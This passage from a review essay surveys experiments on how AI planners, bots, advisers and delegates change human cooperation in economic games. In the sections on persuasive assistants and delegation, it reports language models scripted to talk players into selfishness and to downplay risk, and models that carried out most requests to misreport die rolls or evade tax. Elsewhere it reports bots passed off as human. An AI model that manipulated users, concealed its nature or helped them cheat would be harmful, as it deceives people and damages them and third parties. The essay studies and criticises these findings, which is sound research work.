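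These defectors did not lose money by defecting. For example, a cooperator with seven cooperating neighbours and two defecting ones receives 0.70 and pays 0.45, for a net gain of 0.25. A defector with three cooperating neighbours gains 0.30, but would gain only 0.15 by cooperating. In the experiment, too, defectors earned more on average than cooperators, yet cooperation increased.

Short-term gain can't explain that. McKee and colleagues suggest that people wanted to be fair or to behave like those around them. Conditional cooperation would produce the same result, since the planner surrounded defectors with contributors. The clustering rule leaves defectors mostly with other defectors, so they have few contributors to imitate.

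Of the three studies, this one comes closest to showing that AI can draw on people's better tendencies, because the planner could not reward or fine players. But McKee and colleagues measured players' choices, not their motives, so some who cooperated may just have been conforming to those around them.

They also tested whether the neural network was necessary by writing a simple "encouragement" rule based only on two players' last choices and the round number. For a link between a cooperator and a defector, for instance, the rule suggested breaking the link 4.8% of the time in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, it worked about as well as the neural network it imitated.

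The researchers used two further planners to test whether people cooperate more simply because they have more links. One created about as many links as the trained planner but ignored who had cooperated, and the other created as many as it could. Cooperation fell under both, steeply under the second, which ruled out that explanation.

### One round with a common pool

The players in those two games couldn't run out of anything. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, gave four people a common pool resource that they could use up. The pool holds at most 200 units. Each round, a planner offers some of it to each player, who decides how much to keep as earnings and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%. If *R* is the size of the pool, then

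next *R* = *R* − (total offered) + 1.4 × (total returned), up to a maximum of 200.

The preprint *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) reproduces the screen from an actual round. The planner offered the whole pool of 200 units to the four players, 50 each. They returned 14, 0, 0 and 28, for a total of 42. Multiplied by 1.4, that left 58.8 units for the next round.

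The preprint mistakenly gives the growth factor *r* as 1.4. Its formula multiplies returns by 1 + *r*, so this value would turn 42 units into 100.8. The published paper corrects *r* to 0.4, which matches the screen.

Koster and colleagues compared their planner with hand-written rules that mix equal shares with shares in proportion to what each player last returned. The mix depends on a number *w* between 0 and 1:

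offer to a player = *w* × *R*/4 + (1 − *w*) × *R* × (her last return ÷ everyone's last returns)

With 58.8 units in the pool, the rules lead to very different offers:

| Player | Kept | Returned | Equal (*w* = 1) | Mixed (*w* = 0.5) | Proportional (*w* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 36 | 14 | 14.7 | 17.15 | 19.6 |
| Second | 50 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |
| Third | 50 | 0 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |
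| Fourth | 22 | 28 | 14.7 | 26.95 | 39.2 |

Under the equal rule, the two players who returned nothing get as much as the others. Under the proportional rule, each player gets back 1.4 times what she returned, so nobody can free ride. But after a single selfish choice, the second and third players have nothing to return, so they are offered nothing for the rest of the game.

The group can keep the pool full indefinitely if players return about 71% of what they receive, because 71% multiplied by 1.4 is roughly 100%. Each player then keeps about 14 units a round, or about 570 over a 40-round game. A player who keeps all 50 units in the first round does much better at first, but the game ends if everyone does this.

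### What the common pool planner learned

Koster and colleagues trained their planner to maximise the total that players kept over the game, which they call the surplus. They then tested it and the three hand-written rules on 160 new groups, 40 for each.

The hand-written rules mostly failed. All four players were still active at the end in only 5% of games under the equal rule and 30% under the mixed rule. Under the proportional rule, 60% of games lasted, but never with all four players, and the Gini coefficient was almost 0.4.

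Koster and colleagues report that the planner's groups earned a surplus about 150% larger than groups under the proportional rule, the best of the three other rules. The planner's groups had a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2. About 65% of their games lasted to the end, and in more than half of these all four players were still active. Inequality was even lower under the equal and mixed rules, at about 0.1, but mainly because most of those groups ended up with very little to divide.

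The planner was strict when the pool was low and generous when it was full. It often stopped making offers to a player who had returned nothing, but usually after one to five rounds it made her a larger offer, which gave her a chance to start again. Because offers tended to come before returns, Koster and colleagues think the planner coaxed people into cooperating rather than just rewarded those who already had.

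Koster and colleagues turned this pattern into a rule that people can read. It uses the same formula as the hand-written rules, but sets *w* to (*R*/200) raised to the power of 22. The shares are equal when the pool is full. At 190 units, *w* is about 0.32, and at 160 it is less than 0.01, so the shares depend almost entirely on what players returned. They found that the pool had to be nearly full before the rule shared it equally, because otherwise the readmitted players received too little to take part properly.

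In a second experiment, groups under the readable rule earned about as much as groups under the planner, and their earnings were distributed more equally. Koster and colleagues then trained a new planner on all the data they had collected. Groups under the new planner earned somewhat more than those under the readable rule, again with more inequality.

Players clearly preferred the readable rule. They rated it as fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. Some of this preference may have been for the explanation they were given, because the instructions explained how the readable rule responded to the size of the pool but described only the planner's aim, which was for players to make as much money as possible.

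In the last experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from game to game under the new planner and fell under the proportional rule, even though players under that rule had been told how much they could keep without shrinking the pool. The planner's success is therefore less likely to have depended on novelty.

### Who chooses the goal

The researchers chose each planner's goal. In the common pool game, it was total earnings. McKee and colleagues combined players' wealth with a measure of how good the recommendations were. The voting study came closest to letting players choose the goal, and Koster and colleagues argue that votes free AI researchers from imposing their own idea of fairness. But someone still has to decide who votes and how to count the votes.

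Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a planner trained to win a majority may neglect the minority. In their game, the minority was one rich player, and the planner had to treat her reasonably well because she could stop contributing. A minority whose contributions the group doesn't need would lack this protection. Kulveit and colleagues raise a similar concern about citizens in an economy run by AI.

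The method would work just as well for a worse goal. An employer could record its staff, train virtual employees and search for the smallest bonus that keeps people working. *Do You Trust the Process?* (2025) models an organisation that allocates services with reinforcement learning and can lower their quality to save resources. It warns that institutions with bad intentions could use such algorithms to harm communities, and proposes a quota to limit the organisation's selfishness. A quota only works if somebody outside the organisation can enforce it.

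Players also had more control in the network game, where they could refuse any suggestion. McKee and colleagues say communities should be able to withdraw from such systems, steer them or resist them. In the common pool game, nobody could refuse the planner's allocation, although people can leave an online game much more easily than they can leave a tax system.

Tacchetti and colleagues add that voting on rules is a limited form of democracy, because it leaves out debate, institutions and elected leaders. Koster and colleagues reject the idea of "AI government" and want elected officials to decide which policies to adopt. That seems right, and it is practical because legislators can read the rules. They could debate the common pool formula, change its exponent from 22 to 10 and ask for a new test.

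### From games to real institutions

The stakes in these experiments were small. Players earned up to £8 in the voting study and about $12 in the network game. In the common pool game, a point was worth 0.8 pence, so a player who would have kept 14 points a round lost less than 60 pence if the planner excluded her for five rounds. A family that lost five months of income support might not recover, however generous the next offer was. The finding that short exclusions bring people back into cooperation may therefore not hold for welfare payments.

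The players were also volunteers from crowdsourcing websites. Those in the voting and common pool studies came from Britain and the United States, and Koster and colleagues say they don't know whether the common pool results apply elsewhere. They may not, because Andre and colleagues found that cooperation differs a great deal between countries. A planner trained on virtual players from a very cooperative country such as Sweden could well rely too heavily on cooperation in a place where people expect others to free ride.

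People with more at stake might try to manipulate the planner. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that its rules are not guaranteed to withstand people who look for ways to exploit them. Players could also distort its training. If they knew that researchers were recording them to design next year's rule, they could return very little now so that the planner learned to make larger offers. Volunteers in a half-hour game have little reason to do this, but companies facing a new tax would have a strong incentive.

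Virtual players may also fail when a whole group changes its behaviour at once. Tacchetti and colleagues give the example of the telephone, which people adopted much faster once enough others had one. Recordings made before such a change would be a poor guide to behaviour afterwards.

The same company ran all three studies, and several of the researchers worked on more than one, which is another reason for caution. They tested their results on new groups and published their data, so others can check the analysis. But independent teams would need to repeat the experiments with different people and higher stakes before a government relied on the results. Qin and colleagues extended the common pool planner to networks in 2026, but only in simulation.

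Tacchetti and colleagues, who include researchers from all three studies, wrote in 2025 that the field was still largely at a "proof-of-concept stage". They say AI-designed rules are not ready for real-world use, especially in sensitive areas such as public health or the redistribution of wealth.

A reasonable first trial would have modest stakes and let people leave. Koster and colleagues suggest managing queues in an amusement park or rewarding contributions to an online community. A housing cooperative could also try the common pool formula on a shared repair fund and vote after six months on whether to keep it.

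### When the planner is gone

In all three studies, a planner or rule was in place until the last round, so the results can't show whether people had become more cooperative or were only responding to the system. The rising earnings over three common pool games show only that the effect can last while the planner is running.

Other evidence suggests that the effects of gentle interventions wear off. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) had people draw from a common pool and gave some of them a default, a preset amount to take. A low default reduced what people took and a high default increased it, but in both cases they drifted back to taking about as much as people without a default. The low default lost its effect sooner. The effect of the reminders to borrowers in Sierra Leone also faded.

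A planner may do better than a default because it responds to what people do each round. It may also need to stay in place, as tax offices and courts do, so a drop in cooperation after its removal would not necessarily mean it had failed. But a permanent planner makes the group permanently dependent on whoever runs it, so it becomes more important that members can replace the planner or change its goal.

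Researchers could test cheaply for a lasting effect by switching the planner off halfway through a game and measuring how quickly contributions fell. They could also have participants play the dictator game with strangers before and after the main game. If people who had spent 40 rounds under a good planner then gave more to someone who could do nothing for them, that would be much better evidence of concern for others than the number of units they returned to a pool.

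## Experiments in which AI agents join human groups

The planners in the Google DeepMind experiments were not members of the group. Other researchers have included machines as players, which can contribute or free ride like the human players. Some found that a few simple programs made people much more cooperative, while others found that people took advantage of the machines. Yasseri and colleagues therefore reached a mixed verdict in their review.

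The results differ largely because the experiments were designed differently. They varied in whether people knew which player was a machine, whether selfishness cost another person money, whether the machine could retaliate, and whether players could see who had done what.

### Simple bots in networks

Machines can help most easily when everyone wants the same result. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), Shirado and Christakis gave networks of 20 players a colouring puzzle, which a group solved when no two neighbours had the same colour. People earned more if their group finished sooner, so nobody gained by free riding. About 4,000 people took part, and many of the networks included three bots.

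The bots usually chose the colour that clashed least with their neighbours' colours, but some occasionally chose at random. When centrally placed bots chose at random 10% of the time, 85% of groups finished within the time limit, compared with 67% of groups without bots. The median time fell from 232 seconds to 103, according to Northwestern University's *Bad bots do good*. Bots that never chose at random didn't help, and neither did bots that did so 30% of the time. A group can get stuck when every player has made the best choice given their neighbours' colours but some colours still clash, and an occasional random choice can get the group unstuck.

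In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) studied a social dilemma with 1,024 people in 64 networks of 16. As in McKee and colleagues' network game, cooperating cost a player 5 cents per neighbour and gave each neighbour 10 cents. After each round, some players could make or break a link. In most groups, each person started with one bot among their neighbours.

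Cooperation declined much as usual when the bots always cooperated or copied their human neighbour's last move. An average player had 5.4 neighbours, so cooperating cost her about 27 cents, and each bot that copied her returned only 10 cents. More than half of her neighbours would have had to copy her for cooperation to pay, as in Hintze and Adami's model.

Other bots always cooperated and also gave their human neighbour an extra chance to change her links, which she could decline. The results depended on which changes they offered:

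| What the bots offered | Cooperation in the first round | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| A change to a random link | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| A new link to a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Cutting a link to a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

Introducing people to cooperators failed because many of those people were defectors, who now had more cooperators to exploit. Cutting links to defectors let cooperators cluster together, and they gradually began to earn more than the defectors. Shirado and Christakis compare cutting these links to ostracism without a central authority. It makes selfishness less profitable, so the rise in cooperation is not evidence that people cared more about each other.

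Each row of the table is based on only eight groups. The groups with link-cutting bots also happened to start with low cooperation. Measured from the average starting rate of 68%, their gain is 11 percentage points instead of 19. Cooperation ended at only 61% under the similar clustering rule that McKee and colleagues tested. That is much higher than the 36% in groups without bots, but it suggests that such rules may only slow the decline.

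Shirado and Christakis also tested a single bot with five links. It dropped neighbours who defected and looked for cooperators. It then offered those cooperators the chance to cut links to defectors, and once they had no defecting neighbours left, it offered them links to more cooperators. Cooperation was significantly higher than in groups without a bot. By the later rounds, the bot had moved to the edge of the network and people were sustaining cooperation largely by themselves.

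### Telling people which player is the machine

A bot may get better results if people mistake it for a person. In *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) had people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot. They told some participants the truth about their partner and lied to others. This design separates the effect of how the partner plays from the effect of what people believe the partner is.

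The bots drew more cooperation from people than human partners did, but only when people didn't know their partner was a bot. Those who knew remained biased against the bot even as it cooperated with them.

Disclosing that the bots were bots therefore had a drawback, which a company might be tempted to avoid by disguising them. In Nature Middle East (2019), the ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued that people should have a right to know they are dealing with a bot in most situations, and at least wherever doing so could cause material or psychological harm. Concealment also makes it harder for people to learn whom to trust. Jiang (2025) ran three experiments in which 975 people chose partners from a mixed pool of humans and bots. The bots were more generous than the humans, but when their identity was hidden, people attributed the bots' generous behaviour to humans and the humans' less generous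 behaviour to bots.

When Jiang disclosed which partners were bots, people at first chose them less often. They then learned how each type behaved, and the bots gradually outcompeted the humans. This result is more encouraging than Rahwan's, perhaps because people who choose between partners have a reason to compare them. People had also become far more used to AI by 2025. But a bot's popularity doesn't necessarily help the group, because a bot that wins partners from humans may leave some people with nobody to cooperate with.

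Shirado and Christakis ran eight more groups in which people knew which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them, and the link-cutting bots still worked. The bots helped people choose between human neighbours, and a player who dislikes bots still gains by leaving a defector, so the method didn't depend on goodwill towards machines.

### Exploiting cooperative machines

People might cooperate less with a partner they know is a machine because they expect it to be selfish, or because they expect it to be kind and see a chance to exploit it. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) tested both explanations in *Algorithm exploitation* by asking people what they expected their partner to do.

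In their trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or pass the decision to the second player, who can either give both players 70 points or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. Each point was worth two cents. In three other games, the players chose at the same time. The AI imitated how people had played in all four games.

| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
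|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken (mutual defection is the worst result) | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag hunt (defecting on a cooperator costs the defector) | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from an AI as from a person (none of the differences in expectations was statistically significant), but they cooperated less with the AI in return. The gap was largest in the trust game, where the second player knew that her partner had already taken a risk by trusting her. In the stag hunt, where exploiting a cooperative partner brings no profit, the difference was small and could be due to chance. People were therefore apparently motivated by the money rather than by a wish to beat a machine.

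Guilt seems to explain much of this. Karpus and colleagues found that people felt guilty about exploiting a person but not an AI. That is reasonable if the AI has no welfare and nobody bears the loss, but it is a problem if the AI represents someone, as when drivers refuse to let a self-driving car into their lane and its passengers arrive late. Owners of the public-spirited agents that Forethought proposes would also lose more if strangers felt free to exploit the agents.

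However, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, a later study, found that people in some countries do not exploit machines this way.

Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran a large online experiment with several two-player games in which ChatGPT sometimes made the decision for a human partner. When it did, people were less fair, trusting and cooperative towards that partner, even though a human still bore any loss. One possible reason is that a kind move chosen by ChatGPT is no evidence that the partner is kind.

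Yasseri and colleagues conclude from such results that responding to a partner's actions is separate from feeling obliged to that partner. A machine can follow a cooperative strategy perfectly and still not make people feel the obligation they would feel if a person made the same moves.

### Machines that retaliate

The AI in Karpus and colleagues' trust game could not respond after the second player took the money. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which selfishness can have consequences in later rounds. Of the 234 participants, 180 knowingly played with GPT-5.2 and the rest played with each other. After each round, the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so it lasted five rounds on average.

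In each round, players earned 30 points each if both cooperated and 17 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the cooperator nothing. GPT-5.2 nearly always began by cooperating and usually responded to defection by defecting. A person who always cooperated could therefore expect about 150 points from an average game of five rounds (5 × 30), compared with about 105 for a person who always defected (37 + 4 × 17).

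Even so, people who couldn't talk to GPT-5.2 cooperated in only 49% of rounds. Cooperation broke down in 64% of their games, and the person almost always defected first. A single chat before the game raised cooperation to 84%, almost as high as the 85% reached by chatting before every round. People who chatted before every round cooperated about 8 percentage points more with GPT-5.2 than with a human partner, but the gap was no longer statistically significant in the last three games.

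Anwar and Georgalos therefore found no "machine penalty" (people's tendency to cooperate less with machines) when people could talk. But their experiment can't show that talking removed one, because they ran no games between two people without chat, so nobody knows whether 49% is low for this game. People also had up to two minutes per chat with GPT-5.2 but only 40 seconds with each other, and those who chatted with it attended a different university from those who played with other people.

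The chat may have worked mainly by giving people information. GPT-5.2 typically told them that it would cooperate as long as they did, and then followed through. A printed notice describing its strategy might have worked just as well, which would be easy to test. Cooperation was also the more profitable choice, so the high cooperation rates reflect good judgement at least as much as goodwill.

Anwar and Georgalos also estimate that 40% of people with GPT-5.2 as a partner cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% of those with a human partner. This suggests that people trusted GPT-5.2 more, but the evidence is weak because unconditional and conditional cooperators behave the same way until a partner defects, and few of GPT-5.2's partners saw it defect.

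### Groups in which nobody can single out the machine

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested 236 people in a public goods game with three people and one bot per group. Some participants believed the bot was human, and others knew it was an AI. Each player had 100 tokens a round for ten rounds, and contributions were multiplied by 1.5. Players learned only the group's total, just as people in a large group often see only the overall result.

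The label made almost no difference to contributions, which fell from about 40–50 tokens to 30–40 in both conditions. People who knew about the AI gave an estimated 0.4 tokens less on average, and Mutzner and colleagues could rule out with reasonable confidence a difference of more than 5 tokens either way. About a fifth of participants doubted what they had heard about their group, but excluding them did not change the conclusion.

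The bot's behaviour hardly mattered either, whether it always gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's last average. For every extra token the other players gave on average, a participant gave only about 0.14 tokens more in the next round. A bot that gives 100 tokens instead of nothing raises the average contribution of a participant's three partners by 33, so she would be expected to give fewer than 5 extra tokens.

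People who can't see who gave what can't treat the AI differently. Withholding tokens to exploit it would also have left the two other humans in the group with less. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their result with an experiment by Makovi and colleagues (2025), in which people believed that all their partners were machines and did cooperate less. Letting players punish each other raised cooperation with machines, but only punishment and rewards together closed the gap. The human majority and anonymity may each have protected cooperation in Mutzner and colleagues' groups, but their design can't separate the two effects.

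### When other people may be using AI

AI can affect a group made up entirely of people if some members might consult it. In *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (2026), Atella-Suri and Kube compared 81 people in groups where nobody could use AI with 80 who couldn't use it themselves but knew that others might. Each participant had 20 tokens for a single round of a four-player public goods game.

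Participants contributed an average of 9.53 tokens when nobody could use AI and 7.39 when others might use it, a drop of 22%. The paper gives 29%, which is how much higher the first figure is than the second. The evidence is moderate, since a difference this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

Atella-Suri and Kube expected the opposite in a second game, where a group does only as well as its least hard-working member. Each person had 20 hours to divide between a private project, which paid one coin per hour, and a joint project, which paid everyone 1.6 coins for each hour of the lowest contribution. If all four gave 20 hours, each earned 32 coins, but if one of them gave nothing instead, the other three earned nothing. People whose partners might use AI gave 10.4 hours instead of 12.6, even though AI advice might have reassured them that everyone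 would see the benefit of working hard.

These people also felt less close to the rest of their group and thought others would consider a smaller contribution appropriate. The share of conditional cooperators didn't fall, though they responded somewhat less strongly to what others gave. Their suspicion had some basis, because when the researchers asked each chatbot for advice on the public goods game 100 times, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 95 times and Gemini 3 Fast did so 43 times.

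However, the two groups differed in more than their exposure to AI. People in the second group also learned that others might be allowed something they were not. Some may have given less because the rule seemed unfair, and a similar group told that others could use a calculator might also have given less.

Dvorak and colleagues' experiment makes this explanation more plausible. Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that people who were unsure whether an AI was deciding for their partner behaved normally, and many secretly used the AI themselves. Giving everyone the same tools would largely solve the problem if unequal access is the main cause, but it could make matters worse if people distrust AI advice as such.

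### Later dealings between people

Mutzner and colleagues tested whether people who get used to exploiting machines begin to treat each other the same way. After the main game, participants played one round of the prisoner's dilemma with another member of their group. People who had knowingly played with an AI cooperated about as much as those who thought everyone was human. The test covered only a few minutes of play. Every group also contained a bot, even when participants thought everyone was human, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved after a game without one.

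Over the longer term, habits that people form with conversational AI might carry over to their interactions with other people. Yasseri and colleagues attribute this proposal to Gu and colleagues (2026), who call the effect "norm leakage." Flattering systems might make this worse. But a habit that outlasts one encounter becomes a social norm only if many people share and reinforce it. Only studies that follow people over time could show whether that happens.

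The clearest spillover comes from a driving experiment by Shirado and colleagues (2023), in which pairs of people remotely steered robotic vehicles and repeatedly had to give way to each other. Yasseri and colleagues report that steering-assistance software made people less likely to give way in return, and that the harm persisted after the researchers switched the software off.

The link-cutting bots left each decision to a person, whereas the steering software made the concession itself. If two drivers meet every day on a narrow road and one pulls over today, the other may feel that it is her turn tomorrow. If software moves the car aside, neither driver has done the other a favour, so there is none to return.

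## Experiments in which AI advises or acts for one person

People mostly use AI as a delegate that acts for them or as an adviser that recommends what to do. The delegate in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) was steering software that moved a car aside for its driver. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), a bargaining experiment with 243 people, also included a coach, which reacts to the user's own ideas instead of volunteering recommendations.

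In a social dilemma, the obvious danger is that an AI serving one person will tell her to let others contribute. Experiments show that such systems can push people toward or away from cooperation, depending on what the designers ask of the system, how the user gives her instructions and whether she can change her mind later.

### Cooperative and selfish assistants

In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people for a game about preventing a flood. They played in groups of five for five rounds. In each round, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to contribute. If the group contributed at least 30, an average of six per player, everyone kept their remaining tokens, worth 5 cents each. If it fell short, there was an 80% chance that everyone lost that round's tokens.

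In this game, a player's best choice depends on what the others contribute, whereas in the standard public goods game she always earns more by keeping her tokens. If the other four contribute 24 tokens, a player who adds the missing 6 keeps 4. If she adds nothing, she has only a 20% chance of keeping her 10, which is worth 2 tokens on average. She therefore earns more on average by closing any gap smaller than 8 tokens. But if the others have already reached the target of 30, she can safely give nothing, so each player would prefer that the others meet the target.

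Møller and colleagues ran 307 games. In some groups, players simply chose how much to contribute. In others, each player named an amount, chatted with a language model for at least 30 seconds and then made a final decision. The researchers instructed the model to nudge players to contribute either more or less. Some versions also tailored their arguments to the player's results on a short test of how she liked to divide money between herself and a stranger. Another set of groups read a message in favour of high contributions instead of chatting.

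| Help the players received | Games | Rounds in which the group met the target, out of 5 | Average contribution | Average bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52 | 3.75 | 6.30 | $0.68 |
| Written message | 51 | 3.76 | 6.35 | $0.70 |
| Cooperative assistant | 50 | 4.29 | 6.62 | $0.72 |
| Cooperative assistant, personalised | 52 | 4.20 | 6.57 | $0.71 |
| Selfish assistant | 50 | 2.54 | 5.62 | $0.54 |
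| Selfish assistant, personalised | 52 | 2.04 | 5.41 | $0.49 |

The selfish assistants made their own users poorer. People followed the advice to keep more tokens, and so many rounds failed that players with the personalised version earned 28% less than players with no assistant. But all the players in a group had the same kind of assistant. One person with a selfish assistant in a group with four people who had none might have profited from it, and so had a reason to keep using it.

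### Why the selfish advice lasted

The cooperative assistants' effect faded after the first round, although people kept chatting with them. The selfish assistants' effect remained significant throughout the game. Møller and colleagues worry that selfish behaviour may be easier to entrench than cooperation.

Some of the difference probably comes from the experiment's design. The cooperative assistant typically suggested giving one more token, while the selfish one suggested giving two or three fewer. The selfish assistant also had instructions to play down the risk of a flood. A fairer comparison would have both assistants ask for changes of the same size and describe the risk accurately.

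Cooperation also had less room to rise than to fall. Groups without help already met the target in 3.75 of the 5 rounds, so an assistant could add at most 1.25 rounds but take away up to 3.75. The cooperative assistants produced 43% and 36% of the possible gain, and the selfish ones produced 32% and 46% of the possible loss. By this measure, the two kinds of assistant were about equally effective over the whole game.

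Two things may explain why only one effect lasted. Once a group has met the target, further contributions are wasted, so its members have good reason to ignore requests for more. Groups without an assistant could also learn from the totals they saw after each round, which would leave a cooperative assistant with less to add.

Selfish advice, on the other hand, can cause failures that make it look sensible. One player reasoned that a total of 31 was one token more than the group needed, so she could give 7 instead of 8. If two players in her group do this, the total is 29 and the round fails. The selfish assistant was scripted to tell cooperative people that others were exploiting their generosity. After a failed round, that seems true, even if the assistants caused the failure. Most people are conditional cooperators, so the failure gives them a reason to give less, even without further persuasion.

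The selfish and cooperative assistants also influenced different people. Only the selfish assistants changed the contributions of people who tested as cooperative. Among people who cared mainly about their own earnings, the personalised cooperative assistant raised contributions by presenting them as insurance. This increased cooperation without appealing to concern for others, and it was accurate financial advice in this game.

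The selfish assistant was more a bad adviser than a loyal one, since loyal advice would often have been to help close the gap to the target. In a game without a target, loyal and selfish advice are the same. When Atella-Suri and Kube asked ChatGPT about an ordinary public goods game, it usually recommended giving nothing. AI advice can therefore reduce contributions even if nobody builds a malicious assistant.

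### Advice that changed little

Møller and colleagues list several earlier experiments in which AI assistants had little or no effect on cooperation. They suggest that those assistants explained strategy or filled gaps in people's knowledge, whereas their own tried to persuade. *Norms in Conflict: Why AI Advisors Fail to Improve Human Coordination* (Qiao, Tabarrok, Zubrickas and Cason, 2026) reports a negative result.

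Conflicting norms would be a problem in the flood game too. One player may think everyone should give six tokens, while another thinks whoever gave least in the last round should make up the difference. Even if an adviser explains the target clearly to both, they may still disagree about who should give more.

Players most need to know what the others will do. When Andre and colleagues gave people simple information about what others do and think, more of them cooperated. But an adviser that serves one person usually has no information about the others' plans. In the flood game, each assistant had its own player's pledge and past choices, but not the other four players' new pledges. A single assistant with access to all five pledges could have told everyone how far the group was from 30.

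People may also respond differently to advice from AI than to advice from a person. *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024) compared the two in a stag hunt, a public goods game and a dictator game, each played once. In all three games, people were more cooperative or generous after human advice than after AI advice, and they were willing to pay more for human advice. The dictator game result is the most relevant to concern for others, because the giver can expect nothing in return.

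The paper suggests that AI advice may lack empathy or may give people an excuse to be selfish. But its chatbots were much weaker than today's. It also compares AI advice with human advice, so the AI advice could have been worse than human advice and still better than none.

### Delegation and dishonesty

People who get advice from an AI still decide and act themselves, but having the AI act for them can make it easier to do something wrong. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls and reported them, earning one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest participants earned 35 cents, while those who reported ten sixes earned 60.

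Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program report for them, and instructed it in one of three ways. They could write a rule for each possible roll, such as "if it shows 2, report 2". They could choose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from: an honest set, a somewhat inflated one or one containing only sixes. Or they could set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

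| How people reported | People who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| By writing rules for a program | about 75% |
| By choosing examples for a program | about 50% |
| By setting a goal for a program | about 15% |

The first experiment had 597 participants. The percentages were similar in a second experiment with 801 participants, in which people who were offered a program could still report the rolls themselves. About half chose to delegate. Köbis and colleagues think vague instructions make people feel less guilty about cheating. A person who writes "if it shows 2, report 6" knows that she is ordering a lie, whereas turning a dial towards profit lets her leave the details to the program.

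The 15% figure makes the dial's effect look larger than it was. Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have been counted as honest 14% of the time. Someone who stopped one notch short of full accuracy was counted as a partial cheat. But Köbis and colleagues also compared the numbers that resulted from people's choices, and their main findings held. Vague instructions seem to increase cheating, though probably by less than it appears from the table.

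Most people now instruct AI in ordinary language. When 390 participants wrote such instructions for the same task, they reported asking for some cheating in about a quarter of them. That is close to the rate for written rules, and there was no clear evidence that people asked for more cheating from a machine than from a human agent.

The AI agents complied with requests to cheat much more often than the human agents did. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of the requests to cheat fully, and Llama 3.3 with 79%. Human agents often refused and reported the true rolls, even though refusing cost them money.

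In a version closer to everyday life, participants earned some income and owed a 35% tax on it, which went to the Red Cross. The models carried out roughly 60% of the requests to declare nothing, while human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating across the two tasks. Participants also asked machines to declare slightly less income on average (82.9%) than they asked human agents to declare (85.0%), a difference that would be a lot of money in a national tax system.

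Köbis and colleagues added warnings to the models' instructions. In the die task, a general reminder about fairness and integrity changed GPT-4's behaviour, but the other three models still mostly cheated. An explicit ban on misreporting die rolls worked best when it came at the end of the user's message. This is a problem for developers because they can't write a separate ban in advance for everything a user might cheat at.

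All four models are at least about two years old, and newer ones may refuse more often, so the compliance rates are weak evidence about current systems. The results for rules, examples and dials don't have this problem, because simple programs carried out those instructions, not language models.

Better refusals may not be enough if customers can choose a less scrupulous agent. In a further experiment, Köbis and colleagues let people choose an agent after seeing its past reports. People preferred dishonest agents, human or machine, and were more likely to choose a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person. Ordinary users were making the kind of selection that Hendrycks fears.

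### Delegation as a commitment

Delegation can also make people more cooperative. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) used a game that resembles the flood game but has a single target for the whole game. Each of six players started with 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group contributed 120 in total, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they had a 90% chance of losing it all.

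| Who played | Groups | Groups that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| Six people | 12 | 66.7% |
| Six agents, which people chose from five types | 15 | 87% |
| Six agents, which people set up themselves | 8 | 87.5% |
| Three people and three agents | 16 | 68.8% |

The samples were small. Overall, 20 of the 23 groups that delegated met the target, compared with 8 of the 12 groups that did not delegate. If delegation made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would arise about 16% of the time. The result is therefore only suggestive, though the reasoning behind it is stronger than the statistical evidence.

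People who play the game themselves often begin by contributing 2 units and then wait to see what the others do, hoping to make up any shortfall at the end. That is risky because six players can contribute at most 24 units in one round, so a group with 90 units after nine rounds will fail even if everyone gives the maximum in the tenth.

A player who chooses an agent that always gives 2 can't wait like this, or stop contributing in anger when someone else gives nothing. If all six players choose that agent, the group reaches exactly 120 and each keeps 20. If one chooses an agent that never contributes, the group reaches only 100, and she has a one in ten chance of keeping her 40 units, or 4 on average. So someone who expects the others to give 2 has a selfish reason to do the same.

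People's choices fit this reasoning. Of the 48 people who set up their own agents, 31% made agents that always gave 2 and 41% made agents that contributed when the others gave too little. Only 8% made agents that never gave.

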